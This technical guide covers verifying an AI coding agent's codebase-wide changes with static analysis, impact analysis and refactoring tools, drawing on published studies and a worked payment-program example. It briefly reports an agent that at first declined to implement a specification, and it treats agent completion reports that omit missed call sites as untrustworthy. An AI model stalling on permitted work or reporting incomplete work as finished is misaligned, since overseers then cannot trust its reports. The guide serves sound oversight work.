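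1. The agent, AICode running GPT-5.6 Sol, inspected the code and wrote a specification that covered 110 files.
2. In 14 further sessions, it compared the specification with the code and corrected it. The planned scope grew to 160 files. When the 14th session found nothing to correct, Abenhaïm froze the specification.
3. The agent wrote the code in three steps, and a separate session fixed the compiler, type and unit-test errors.
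4. In 17 sessions, the agent compared the code with the frozen specification and corrected it. Abenhaïm stopped after two consecutive sessions found nothing, and counted this as convergence.

The agent made about 85 corrections to the specification and 116 to the code. The first figure is approximate because Abenhaïm lost some of the records and assumed five corrections for each affected session. The whole change took three days and cost $2,430. Nobody ran the program by hand until the change was finished. It then behaved as specified, the existing unit tests showed no regression, and Abenhaïm saw no bugs while using it in about 30 later sessions.

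Freezing the specification prevented the agent from redefining the task during the final checks, but it did not make the list of files complete. The plan covered 160 files and passed the last check of the specification, but the finished change touched 189. At least 29 files were outside the plan, although some of those edits may have been incidental.

The number of corrections also didn't reliably show how much work remained. The fifth check of the code led to two corrections, the eighth to 13 and the 15th to ten, before the last two found nothing. All the checks used the same agent, so they could all have missed the same errors.

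Thirty sessions without a bug are also limited evidence. A fault that appeared independently in one session out of 30 on average would stay hidden for 30 sessions about 36% of the time. Abenhaïm acknowledges the other main limits, which are that the study covered one task with no comparison and that the author both designed the agent and assessed the result. The session logs are public but the code is private, so nobody else can repeat the work on the same program. Abenhaïm answered "I don't" when a reader on the Hugging Face page for *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* asked how the author knew that the agent had made the right choices where the request left them open.

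### One large change or many small ones

The agent in that study at first declined to implement the specification, arguing that a partial change would leave the code inconsistent. Making the whole change at once avoids intermediate states that mix the old and new designs, but it makes faults harder to locate. Wright notes that engineers can find the cause of a failed test fairly easily in a change of 25 files, but not in one of 10,000. A very large change is also more likely to conflict with other people's work.

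Google therefore divides large changes into pieces that engineers can test, review and merge independently. A tool called Rosie splits the edits by project and owner, then runs every test that depends on the files in each piece. Some tests run many times as a result, which Google accepts because engineers' time costs more than computing time. In the identifier migrations, three developers submitted 595 changes over 12 months, which went to 306 reviewers in 149 teams.

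Wright found that project owners often gave even small changes only a cursory look because they trusted the engineers who had produced them. For many mechanical changes, Google now uses one expert reviewer, whose software approves edits that match the expected pattern and leaves unusual ones for the expert to inspect.

Review can also limit the pace of a migration. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes moving 5,359 test files to a newer testing library in three months. Reviewers were the bottleneck, so the team limited how many changes it generated each week. In another migration, between two Java time libraries, the team split the work, so it needed temporary conversion functions wherever new code met old code. If an overseer wants the old library gone, the record needs separate rows for these functions.

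*1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) describes a similar process at Spotify, where the agent replaced only the scripts that edited the code, while the existing system still chose the repositories and handled pull requests, reviews and merging. Spotify estimates that this saved 60–90% of the time needed to write the changes by hand. It advises engineers to request one change at a time, because an agent given several related changes may run out of context or deliver only part of the work.

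Spotify had merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests by 2026, most of them without human review, according to its *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*. That total includes changes made by ordinary scripts. Spotify had 76% more pull requests to review across all its development work. Merging safe changes automatically saves reviewers' time, but depends on good tests. In the dataset migration, the repositories in scope rarely had unit tests that ran during a build, so the teams that owned them had to test the agent's changes by hand.

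A migration may be incomplete even if every small change in it is correct. Spotify merged 240 pull requests in the dataset migration, but a reader can't tell from that number alone how many of the 1,800 pipelines had moved, since one pull request may cover several pipelines. The overseer needs to match the merged changes to a single list of sites.

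## Finding every reference by static analysis

The overseer can build a list of sites without relying on the agent by analysing the program. There are five common methods. Each interprets more of the programming language than the one before it, and most also need more of the program to work.

| Method | What it lists | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | Lines that contain a given string | The files |
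| Syntax-tree search | Calls with a given name and number of arguments | A parser for the language |
| Symbol index | Names that refer to a given declaration | Installed dependencies and a finished index |
| Compiler, after somebody deletes the old definition | References that no longer match anything | A full build of every variant, with regenerated code |
| Call graph | Calls that may reach a given method | The whole program and its starting points |

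All five follow references, so none will list the monthly statement that adds yen to euros.

### Searching the text

A search for `charge` returns every line that contains the word, including comments, settings and calls to the battery class. It needs no build and works in any language. Searching for `charge(` gives a shorter list but misses Java method references such as `gateway::charge`, which pass the method along without calling it.

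Search tools also skip files. The popular search program ripgrep, according to its *User Guide*, ignores hidden files, binary files and anything the project's `.gitignore` file excludes from version control by default, and it does not follow symbolic links. Many teams keep generated code out of version control, so the six generated sites in the payment program might never appear in the results. Build settings are often in hidden folders such as `.github`. The option `-uuu` turns off the first three filters, and `--follow` makes ripgrep follow symbolic links.

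Code search on a hosting site leaves out more. GitHub's code search excludes generated code and bundled copies of other projects, and it covers only the default branch. Its documentation states that "Exhaustive search is not supported". It returns at most 100 results, so it could show at most a quarter of the 400 payment sites.

The number of false results a text search returns depends mostly on the name being searched for. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, had Claude models list every call to a given function. In the web framework hono, text search gave 100% precision for the distinctive name `decodeBase64` but only 7% for `parseAccept`. False results take up the overseer's time but don't hide anything. A site that uses another name, such as `debit`, is a greater danger because the search misses it.

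For renames, text search can work better than reference lookup because it also matches names in comments. Xu also had agents rename six functions in a Python library, each used in two to six files. Agents with text search succeeded in every run. Agents with a tool that returned the locations of references succeeded in 67% of runs, or 83% when the tool also returned the surrounding lines. Agents failed one rename with both versions of the tool because the old name remained in a comment, which the tool doesn't count as a reference. The experiment was small, with only two or three runs per rename.

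### Searching by syntax and by symbol

A syntax-tree search parses each file and looks for a code structure instead of a string. In the payment program, the overseer could search for calls to anything named `charge` with exactly one argument. This skips comments and calls the agent has already converted. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) suggests the parser toolkit tree-sitter for languages with few analysis tools, since it can extract imports and simple calls without a compiler. But syntax alone can't distinguish `gateway.charge(x)` from `battery.charge(x)`, because the difference lies in the types of `gateway` and `battery`.

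A symbol index resolves each name to its declaration. Most developers use one through a language server, the program behind an editor's "find references" command. When agents looked for calls to five functions in the same Python library, 24% of the call sites they reported using text search were false, compared with none when they used a language server.

The agents' recall, however, was about 67% with either tool. Xu scored them against a list produced by pyright, the language server they were using, so pyright could have given them the third of the references they missed. Xu attributes the gap to the agents not being thorough. An overseer should therefore run the query from a script and keep its full output instead of asking an agent to make the list.

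The index can also be incomplete without any warning. When Xu queried pyright for the references to one function, it returned only the definition. Waiting 40 seconds made no difference, but the same query returned 14 results after Xu's program opened all the source files. Another Python server found only five of the function's 15 references. Comparing the results with a text search would expose gaps this large, because a name that appears on dozens of lines is unlikely to have only one reference.

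A search can also miss references when a program has build variants, with some files only for Windows and others only for Linux. According to *Navigation features*, the documentation for Go's language server, a search that starts in `foo_windows.go` never returns uses in `bar_linux.go`. The overseer has to repeat the search for each variant. The server's call-hierarchy view also omits calls whose target is determined only at run time, so the documentation recommends running a references query as well.

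### Deleting the old definition

In a language such as Java, the overseer can delete the old method from a scratch copy and compile it. The compiler then reports the file and line number of each reference that no longer matches a declaration. Doing this to the payment program before the agent starts gives 382 errors, which cover 95.5% of the 400 sites. They consist of 352 direct calls, 24 interface calls and six calls in generated code. Repeating the build on the agent's finished version gives 16 errors.

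Several details can make the error list too short:

- **Other declarations.** `charge(amount)` must go from the interface and from every class that implements it. If a class also has a more general version, such as `charge(Object)`, Java may silently switch the old calls to that one.
- **Error limits.** The standard Java compiler prints only the first 100 errors unless somebody raises the limit. An error in one module can also stop the build before it reaches the modules that depend on it.
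- **Generated code.** Somebody must regenerate it first, or the compiler may check a hand-edited copy.
- **Build variants.** The compiler checks only the code that the current settings include.

The last problem is severe in the Linux kernel, where build settings can in principle include or exclude any line. In *JMake*, Lawall and Muller (2017) studied about 12,000 kernel changes. For most, the setting that turns on as many options as possible was enough to compile the changed lines, provided the developer had chosen the right processor architecture. They point out that a developer who doesn't know the relevant options may wrongly believe that the compiler has checked a fix.

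The tool JMake flags changed lines that never reach the compiler. It usually won't flag a site the agent forgot, because that line hasn't changed, so the overseer has to build every variant in scope. To check whether a build covers a particular file, the overseer can put a deliberate error in the file and see whether the build fails.

Python and JavaScript look up a function's name only when the program reaches the call. If an agent renames a function but misses one of the calls to it, the program can start and run normally until it reaches that call. Type checkers can catch some of these missed calls earlier where developers have declared types.

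### How a tool builds a call graph

The compiler confirms that a call matches a declaration, but not which code will run. That matters when the old form still compiles. Suppose only card payments need a new step before `charge`. The overseer must then know which calls can reach the card version. Here is a small Java program with one interface and two implementations:

```java
interface Gateway { void charge(long amount); }

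class CardGateway implements Gateway {
    public void charge(long amount) { sendToCard(amount); }
    void sendToCard(long amount) { }
}

class BankGateway implements Gateway {
    public void charge(long amount) { sendToBank(amount); }
    void sendToBank(long amount) { }
}

class Shop {
    public static void main(String[] args) {
        Gateway g = new CardGateway();
        g.charge(500);
    }
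}
```

The simplest approach, class hierarchy analysis, links the call in `main` to both versions of `charge`, because both classes implement the interface. A more selective method is Rapid Type Analysis, which Go's *Finding unreachable functions with deadcode* (2023) explains with a similar example. Leaving constructors aside, it works like this in Java:

1. Start with `main`, where the program begins.
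2. Read its body, which creates a `CardGateway` and calls `charge` on a `Gateway`.
3. Match that interface call with the classes the program has created so far. Only `CardGateway` fits, so add an edge from `main` to `CardGateway.charge`.
4. Read the body of `CardGateway.charge` and add an edge to `sendToCard`.
5. Read `sendToCard`. It contains no new calls or classes, so stop.

If `sendToCard` created a `BankGateway`, the analysis would go back to the third step and add an edge from `main` to `BankGateway.charge`. It would do this even though `main` would have made its call before the `BankGateway` was created, because Rapid Type Analysis ignores the order of events. It repeats the steps until it finds nothing new.

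The finished graph omits `BankGateway` because the program never creates an instance of it. The payment change must still update `BankGateway.charge`, because the class won't compile once the interface requires a currency. Even a correct analysis of reachable code can therefore omit places that the compiler would flag.

The method also needs a complete program with a starting point. A library has no `main`, so developers usually start the analysis from its tests, and it misses any code that no test reaches. Go's tool for finding unreachable functions leaves generated files out of its report by default.

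### How edges disappear

Suppose the shop reads the name of its gateway class from a settings file and creates the object by reflection. The program no longer contains `new CardGateway()`, so the third step has no class to match. To be cautious, a tool can add every plausible target. Go's tool, for example, treats a reflective call as able to reach any method of any type that the program converts to an interface. The list may be long, but it is less likely to omit the real target.

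Other tools omit the edge. Rafieian and colleagues traced the omission in OPAL, the Java tool from the earlier example, to a few lines of its source code. Those lines accept a class name only if it is a constant, so they reject a variable even when it can hold only one value.

Dependency injection has a similar effect. In this common design, a framework creates objects according to settings or annotations and passes them to the code that needs them, so the application may never create a `CardGateway` itself. Frameworks can also call the application's methods. For example, when an Android app calls `execute()` on a background task, the system runs the task's `doInBackground()` method. No line in the app calls `doInBackground()`, so a tool needs a built-in description of Android to connect the two methods.

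Static analysis can also miss calls that pass through code in another language. Many standard Java methods run native code, which the analysis can't read, so the tool's developers must describe its effects by hand. WALA, another Java tool, had no such description for a method that looks up a class's fields, so it missed the calls that followed. It even lost track of an object that one program had stored in a map, an ordinary data structure, and later retrieved. Go's tool handles reflection cautiously but ignores calls that come only from assembly code.

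The problem arises in everyday JavaScript code. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues, 2022) gives the example `obj["My" + "Phone"]()`, which joins two strings and calls the function stored under the resulting name. The tool studied in the paper found the call-graph edge for `obj.MyName()` but not for this call.

### How many calls the tools miss

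To measure these losses, researchers run a program, record its calls, and check which ones are missing from the static graph. Chakraborty and colleagues did this with two variants of a static call-graph tool on ten versions of a to-do-list application, most of them built with different web frameworks. The variant that mostly ignored functions that the program passes from one function to another found 37% of the recorded call edges on average, while the variant that followed them found 76%.

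Of the edges that the better variant missed, 70% involved names computed at run time, as in `obj["My" + "Phone"]()`. These names came from loops, parameters, other objects and joined strings, so no single improvement would recover most of the missed edges. Higher recall could also make the graph almost useless as a list of calls. For the version built with React, the better variant found nearly all the recorded calls, but those calls made up less than 5% of its edges.

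Android tools performed worse. Samhi, Just and colleagues (2024), in *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis*, ran 13 tools on 1,000 apps and compared them on the 126 apps that every tool could process. On average, the tools missed 61% of the methods that ran. About a fifth of the missed methods were ones the app's own code never called, such as those the Android system starts. The rest were further along the chain of calls. More selective algorithms produced smaller call graphs but missed more methods. FlowDroid, for example, missed an average of 1,294 methods per app with class hierarchy analysis and 1,965 with its most selective option.

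The 61% figure is a poor guide to an ordinary server program because Android apps depend heavily on calls from frameworks, and several of the 13 tools build on FlowDroid and so share its gaps. None of the five tool authors who replied to Samhi and colleagues was surprised, because they had not aimed for a complete call graph. Still, the result shows that an overseer shouldn't assume a graph is complete just because it comes from an established tool.

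The newest measurement covers WALA, OPAL and Soot, three widely used Java tools. Across three collections of programs, Rafieian and colleagues found 1,459 calls that occurred at run time but were missing from a static call graph. On the 28 real-world programs used for all three tools, WALA missed 241 calls, OPAL 507 and Soot 606. These figures are raw counts, so they don't give error rates. They include a missing call only if the calling method is in the static graph, so when a tool misses a whole region of a program, only the calls leading into that region are counted.

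### Warnings about unresolved calls

A tool that drops a call could at least report where it gave up. Rafieian and colleagues built a system called CGRizz to add such warnings. For each missing call, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 studies the program and the tool's source code and proposes a cause. CGRizz accepts the explanation only if three checks agree:

1. Extra code in the running program detects the proposed pattern and links it to the missing call.
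2. A small test program with the same pattern reproduces the omission.
3. A warning inserted at the suspected place in the tool appears when the tool analyses the test program.

CGRizz explained 151 of the 1,459 missing calls in this way, taking about 30 minutes for each. It matched another 1,227 to causes it had already confirmed and failed to explain the other 81. A manual audit found all 151 explanations correct. The matching was less accurate. CGRizz had assigned the correct cause to 86 of the 100 matched calls sampled.

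The warnings then become part of the tool, so an overseer can use them on a new program without running that program. To estimate how well the warnings work on new programs, Rafieian and colleagues learned them from 80% of their programs and applied them to the rest. The warnings covered 74% of the missing calls for WALA, 82% for Soot and 92% for OPAL. The WALA figure had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, depending on which programs were held out. They calculated these figures from the matched groups without rerunning the tools. In a direct test on eight new programs, the warnings flagged 23 of 29 causes.

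Rafieian and colleagues did not measure false alarms, because a warning about a call that no run had recorded might still be correct. Some warnings were too general to identify the real cause. Even so, a warning gives the overseer a line of code to record as "not examined", which a silent omission does not.

A tool's score on a standard test suite is a weak guide to how well it will find calls in the overseer's own program, because only 2.9% of the calls missed in real programs matched a pattern from the small programs written for testing.

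Before the migration, a team can also rewrite the code that the tools can't follow. A coding agent using CGRizz's reports did this successfully in 30 of 47 cases. In one program, replacing a single reflective step with ordinary code restored 31 missing calls. If a team replaced the payment program's reflective lookups with direct calls, the compiler could check those sites too.

### Recording calls while the program runs

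Static tools miss some calls, so it helps to also record calls as the program runs. The overseer can make the old `charge` log its call stack each time it is called, then run the program. Every entry is a real use, including uses through reflection or an alias. TamiFlex, an older Java tool, records the targets of reflective calls and adds ordinary calls to the program so that static analysis can follow them.

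A recording covers only what the program did during the recording. Samhi and colleagues gave each Android app five minutes of random input, which ran an average of 8% of its methods. Chakraborty and colleagues wrote scripts for their small to-do applications and reached at least 97% of the application code in nearly all of them. For a larger shop application, they got no further than loading it, which ran 36% of the code.

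In the payment program, a month of logs from live use would probably include most of the aliases but miss the yearly refund job. The overseer could start that job by hand, but only if they knew it existed. An empty log therefore doesn't show that nothing uses the old method.

### Giving the structure to the agent

If static analysis finds sites that agents miss, giving agents the results might help. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding comments to Python code. The comments listed each function's callers, the functions it called and similar links. The agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.1-codex, had to find the functions that needed changing to fix a reported bug. The prompt didn't mention the comments.

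The agent's first five suggestions included every correct function in 85.4% of 274 tasks, up from 83.2%. The agent also used 1.6 fewer tool calls per task, but read about 10% more text. The clearest benefit was consistency. Over ten runs on a set of 50 tasks, the standard deviation of that percentage fell from 4.3 to 2.2 points.

These results don't show that the comments would help an agent find 400 call sites, because 84% of the 274 tasks had only one correct function. Lin and colleagues also deliberately left out links that their tools couldn't establish with confidence, so an agent that treated the list of callers as complete would miss some.

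Offering the analysis as an optional tool may achieve less. In a pilot of 20 tasks, Lin and colleagues found that agents mostly ignored a call-graph tool and searched the text instead. Xu also found that agents preferred text search when looking for a bug, but they chose the language server about half the time when the task was to list every call.

An agent that works through the compiler's 382 errors will probably miss fewer of those sites. The overseer can still check them by repeating the build, but needs another method for the 18 that the compiler doesn't report.

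### The static step in the payment program

In the agent's finished version, the overseer now deletes `charge(amount)` from the interface and all its implementations. The overseer then deletes the generated files, runs the generator and builds every variant. The table shows what happens to the 30 missing sites.

| Kind of site | Missing | Exposed by the build | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | 6 | 6 | 0 |
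| Calls through an interface | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Generated code | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Reflective calls | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Configuration or template entries | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **Total** | **30** | **16** | **14** |

The 16 errors are enough to reject the agent's report, and they are easy to repair because each one includes a location. After the agent fixes them, including the template behind the generated code, the build succeeds, but 14 sites are still wrong.

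A call graph might add a few of the reflective calls if the tool can work out the names. Otherwise, a text search for `getMethod` will list the usual places where the program looks up a method by name, but it won't show which of them lead to `charge`, so somebody has to read or run each one. For the configuration entries, the overseer can search for the names of the payment classes and follow any aliases defined nearby. This may still miss an alias such as `debit` if it is defined in a file outside the search, and the overseer would then need to estimate how many sites remain.

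## Predicting indirect effects with change impact analysis

A reference search shows where a program uses a method, but not which of those places rely on how the method behaves. Suppose the payment program has a method `recentCharges(customer)` that returns a customer's charges with the newest first. While adding currencies, the agent changes it to group the charges by currency. The name, parameters and return type stay the same, so every caller still compiles, including the refund screen:

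```java
List<Charge> charges = ledger.recentCharges(customer);
refund(charges.get(0));   // assumes the newest charge comes first
```

The screen may now refund the wrong charge. A reference search lists this line alongside calls that only add up the charges, where order doesn't matter. The search also omits any code that receives the sorted list from one of the callers.

Change impact analysis tries to predict which places a change will affect. It starts from a seed change, an edit made to achieve the purpose of the work, and produces an impact set, the parts of the program predicted to need attention because of the seed. Here the new sort order is the seed, and the refund screen belongs in the impact set. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2026) uses a similar sorting example. In its data on bug fixes, a seed change directly addresses the bug report,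 while an impacted place needs to change only because of the seed.

### Dependencies, history and wording

The simplest way to predict an impact set is to follow the program's dependencies outwards from the seed. This misses dependencies that are absent from the call graph, and it lists many places that are connected to the seed but unaffected by it. *From Seed to Scope* (Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) tested this method on 100 bug fixes in Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation. Following calls and class membership found an average of 64.7% of the other methods that the developers had changed, but precision was only 7.6%. In 54% of the fixes, at least one affected method had no such link to the seed.

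Version history can reveal some of these hidden links. If developers changed `ChargeService` in 40 commits and also changed `MonthlyStatement` in 30 of them, a tool can suggest checking the statement whenever somebody edits the service. The confidence of this co-change rule is 30/40, or 75%. Its support is the share of all commits that contain both files, which would be 1.5% in a history of 2,000 commits. *GitCF* (Kitabayashi and Kobayashi, 2026) cites a study of Apache projects in which 91% of the pairs that tended to change together had no static dependency between them.

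In *The Construction of an Empirical Dataset of Incomplete Software Changes*, Ramadhanty, Pârtachi and colleagues (2026) matched bug-causing changes with their later fixes so that they could test co-change rules on real omissions. If a fix edited an existing file that the original change had not touched, they counted that file as overlooked. They found overlooked files in 1,109 of 2,428 pairs (45.7%). This rate doesn't apply to ordinary changes, because every pair began with a change that caused a bug. The count may also include files that the original developer had no reason to edit.

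Co-change rules could identify 69.7% of the overlooked files, but often ranked them too low to be useful. When the original change was a single commit, the first 20 suggestions contained about 27% of these files on average, and included at least one overlooked file in about 39% of cases.

Comparing the wording of commits helps somewhat. In one case from Kitabayashi and Kobayashi, a developer of the HBase database raised the version of the Thrift library in the main build file, `pom.xml`, but forgot to update a rule in `hbase-thrift/pom.xml` that restricted which versions the project could use. Co-change rules, which are based on which files changed together in the past, ranked the forgotten file seventh because the main build file changes alongside so many others. The tool GitCF also searched for past commits with similar words, such as "bump" and "thrift", and ranked the forgotten file second.

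GitCF's first ten suggestions included a forgotten file for 40.3% of 543 real omissions, compared with 32.2% for the best older method. Kitabayashi and Kobayashi chose GitCF's settings using the same omissions, so it may do slightly worse on new ones.

Text similarity can also link pieces of code directly. *Enhancing Code Understanding for Impact Analysis* (Yan, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes ATHENA, a tool that uses a neural network to turn each method into a list of numbers representing its meaning. ATHENA adjusts these numbers using the method's callers, the methods it calls and the other members of its class, then ranks all methods by similarity to the seed. In 81.5% of 4,405 tasks, the first ten results included at least one affected method, but the figure fell to 61.6% for methods outside the seed's own class. This is a weak test of completeness, because the average task had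 about 15 affected methods.

Some effects lie outside the program's source code. *Toward Semantically-Seeded, Graph-Propagated Impact Analysis Across Software Artifacts* (Seedat, 2026) describes monitoring alerts that refer to a measurement by name, often from a separate repository. If an agent renames the measurement, the alert's query matches nothing, so the alert never fires and no error appears. Seedat proposes extracting these names from the alert settings and adding them to the dependency graph, but has tested the general approach only on a toy payment system with 13 items.

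### Refining the list with a language model

A language model can read the reason for a change and remove candidates that are connected to the seed but irrelevant. RIPPLE, Yadavally and Nguyen's tool, does this in four steps:

1. Collect the methods changed in the 100 most recent commits that touched the seed's file.
2. Add the methods they call and the other members of their classes.
3. Ask a model to write a plan for the change from the bug report and the seed.
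4. Ask a model several times which candidates the plan affects, and keep only those it selects every time.

The first two steps found 76.8% of the affected methods (recall), and 6.3% of the methods they returned were affected (precision). When GPT-4o did the last two steps, precision rose to 28.2% but recall fell to 36.3%. Keeping every method that the model selected at least once gave 17.5% precision and 51.3% recall. In 31 of the 100 fixes, the default version found no affected methods.

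Models did worse without a list of candidates. In *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis*, Stengg, Macho and Pinzger (December 2025) gave GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini the names of the seed changes in 40 commits and a link to the earlier version of the code. Both models had a median F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0%, so each model named no affected places correctly in at least half the commits. Showing the models the seed edits raised GPT-5's upper-quartile F1 from 22% to 40%, but the median stayed at zero. The test was harsh because the models had to read the code through web search and give the exact full name of each place.

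The same team's newer tool, katIA, takes the seeds and uses static analysis to list the code directly connected to them, such as a method's callers and the methods it calls. A language model then removes unlikely candidates and adds others that it predicts are missing. To test katIA, three labellers classified 1,931 changed pieces of code from 263 commits in 22 Java projects, with 498 labelled as seeds, 1,327 as impacted and 106 as unrelated.

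One version of katIA does this with a single prompt. The other uses three agents. The first gathers evidence about each candidate, the second revises the list, and the third formats the answer. The table shows the average results across commits.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Matching by full name* | | | |
| Static analysis alone | 15.8% | 23.5% | 14.6% |
| katIA, one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.9% | 23.1% | 22.4% |
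| katIA, one prompt, Qwen3 Coder Plus | 32.2% | 28.6% | 25.2% |
| katIA, three agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.9% | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| *Matching by class and entity name* | | | |
| katIA, three agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 38.0% | 33.3% |
| RIPPLE, GPT-4o (approximate comparison) | 28.2% | 36.3% | 25.0% |

The full name includes a method's package and parameter types, so a model can choose the right method and still fail by getting a parameter type wrong. The looser match ignores those details. The average F1 is lower than both average precision and average recall because Stengg and colleagues calculated F1 for each commit before averaging, and precision and recall were often far apart within a commit.

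With Gemini, the single prompt had twice the precision of static analysis but no better recall. The three agents raised recall by about ten percentage points, taking a median of 11 seconds and costing less than one US cent per commit. Stengg and colleagues did not test whether the gain came from dividing up the task or from making more model calls.

The comparison with RIPPLE is rough because the two evaluations chose their seeds differently, and RIPPLE predicts only methods, while katIA also includes fields and classes. RIPPLE's figures also cover only 100 commits, half of them from a group with more than five changed methods.

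### What one-third recall means for 30 affected places

Suppose a change affects 30 places besides the seed. With 33.8% recall, katIA would find about ten of them and miss 20. At 32.9% precision, its list would contain about 31 places, of which 21 would be false alarms. Because the list would be about as long as the correct one, the overseer couldn't tell from its length that two-thirds of the affected places were missing.

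The table applies the average scores of several methods to the same 30 places. Results for a single change can differ widely.

| Method | Places to read | Affected places found | Affected places missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history alone | 105 | 5 | 25 |
| Dependencies alone | 255 | 19 | 11 |
| RIPPLE's candidates before the model refines them | 366 | 23 | 7 |
| RIPPLE, selected at least once | 88 | 15 | 15 |
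| RIPPLE, selected every time | 39 | 11 | 19 |
| katIA, three agents, full name | 31 | 10 | 20 |

Tool developers often try to maximise F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight. An overseer looking for omissions should usually care more about recall, since a missed place does more harm than a false alarm. *Software World Models* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for weighing these harms. Suppose reading a place takes five minutes, repairing it takes 30, and leaving it broken eventually loses ten hours. If the chance that the place is affected is *p*, reading it takes 5 + 30*p* minutes on average, including any repair, and ignoring it loses 600*p* minutes. Reading it takes less time on average whenever *p* is above 5/570, or about 0.9%.

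On these figures, even RIPPLE's list of 366 candidates is worth reading, since about 6% of them are affected. Reading it would take about 30 hours, though, and the list would still miss seven places. For a cosmetic change, where a missed place does little harm, the shorter list might be enough.

### How far the scores can be trusted

These studies use the changes developers made as the reference answers. A place that a tool lists but the developer forgot therefore counts as a false alarm, and a place that both missed isn't counted at all. Ramadhanty and colleagues' results suggest that developers forget files often enough for this to matter. Precision could be better than reported, and recall could be worse if tools and developers tend to miss the same places.

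The labels are also uncertain. In the 100 commits that all three katIA labellers examined, the sets of code that any two labellers marked as impacted overlapped by an average of 51% (shared items as a percentage of all items in either set). Scored against another labeller's answers, a labeller would have an F1 of roughly 68%. The labellers had an easier task than katIA, because they only had to classify code that the developers had already changed. A score of 33% is still low by this standard, but even a perfect tool might not get close to 100% against these labels.

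Small bug fixes are also a poor guide to codebase-wide changes. The katIA commits changed at most five Java source files, not counting tests, and contained about five impacted pieces of code on average. The evaluation excluded configuration files, so it would have missed the payment program's aliases.

RIPPLE's results suggest that recall may be lower for larger changes. Recall averaged 42.7% for fixes that changed up to five methods and 29.8% for larger ones. Among the larger fixes, it was 52.1% for those within one file and 25.0% for those spanning several. Even these multi-file fixes were much smaller than a 400-site change.

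Newer models may do better. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have been superseded, and the models in katIA could not open the repository. A current coding agent can search the code, read the callers and run experiments, but its advantage in predicting indirect effects is unclear. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) gave agents related tasks, such as finding the tests relevant to a change, and let them search the repository. The agents failed to open any correct file in 27–35% of cases. The benchmark also includes 58 tasks about finding further files affected by a known edit, but these agent runs did not cover them.

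Running the changed system and recording what breaks avoids relying on developers' edits. Su and colleagues did this with artificial systems of several services and libraries, then trained a small language model on the results. Its predictions of which components would break had an F1 of 57.1%, compared with 43.1% for following dependencies. The model was better at finding links missing from the dependency graph, but following dependencies worked better for links the graph recorded. These scores are for whole components, so they can't be compared with katIA's. The method depends on tests, so it would miss the wrong refund if no test covered the refund screen.

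### Using an impact set in a review

The evidence supports using impact sets to decide what to read first. The overseer can start with the places that several methods suggest, then work through the longer list of dependencies and past co-changes. *Change Impact Recommendation for JavaScript* (2026) treats co-change history as a reason to inspect a function, without assuming that the change affects it. A later tool, *Caprese* (2026), combines this history with dependencies recorded while the program runs to rank places to inspect.

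The agent should add a row for each suggestion to its record of sites. *StateHarness* (2026), a system for tracking long coding projects, requires the agent to either change each relevant place or record why it needs no change. The system normally searches for affected places after events such as a changed signature or a deleted file, but not after an edit inside a method's body, so it probably would not search when the agent changed the sort order of `recentCharges`.

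To cover such cases, the overseer can ask the agent to list every behaviour it changed, even where the signature stayed the same. For the payment program, the list should include the new sort order and the fact that ledger amounts may now be in different currencies. The overseer can then use each item as a seed and draw specific questions from the resulting impact set. For example, somebody can read the code to check whether the refund screen relies on the first charge being the newest. Asking about the monthly statement might reveal that it adds yen to euros.

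An impact set cannot prove that nothing else is affected. Suppose three affected places remain, and a tool with katIA's recall has a 33.8% chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the tool has a 29% chance of finding none of them. The real chance is probably higher, because places that the agent missed may also be hard for the tool to find.

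## Making or repeating the change with a refactoring tool

Part of a codebase-wide change often follows a fixed rule, such as renaming a method or adding a parameter to every call. A refactoring tool can apply such a rule to the whole program, so nobody has to predict or remember which places it affects. Java IDEs such as IntelliJ IDEA, Eclipse and NetBeans include these tools. OpenRewrite, a separate program, applies larger collections of rules to migrate whole projects.

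### How the tool makes a change

Suppose a developer uses an IDE to add a currency to `charge(amount)`. The tool works in three stages:

1. It finds every reference that resolves to this method, including calls through the interface, and ignores the battery class.
2. It checks preconditions, which are conditions that must hold for the change to be safe. For example, no class may already have an unrelated method `charge(amount, currency)`. If a check fails, the tool warns the developer or refuses to continue.
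3. It rewrites the declarations and all the references by the same rule, inserting the currency value that the developer supplied.

A refactoring tool updates every reference it finds, whereas an agent that edits files one by one can stop too soon. Shi and colleagues found a shortfall in edited files, mainly in changes to more than about five files. The agents often edited the core files correctly but failed to carry the change through to outlying calls, configuration and test data.

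A refactoring tool can't tailor the change to each place in the code. If the developer supplies `"EUR"`, every call gets it, whereas an agent can read the surrounding code and pass the customer's own currency. Like name resolution, the tool also misses most reflective calls and aliases.

### Calling the tool, or comparing with it

The overseer can have the agent call a refactoring tool for the mechanical part of the change, or let the agent edit by hand and then run the tool on a copy of the original code. In the second case, the overseer lists the places that the agent and the tool each changed and examines every place that appears in only one list.

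In the payment program, the tool would change the 352 direct calls and 24 interface calls. Assuming that the copy contains no generated files, the comparison looks like this:

| | Tool changed it | Tool did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent changed it | 366 | 4 | 370 |
| Agent did not | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Total** | **376** | **24** | **400** |

The ten places that only the tool changed are calls the agent missed. The four that only the agent changed are two reflective calls and two configuration entries. Somebody should read all four because no rule supports them. Comparing the tool's changes with the agent's can't reveal the 20 places that neither changed.

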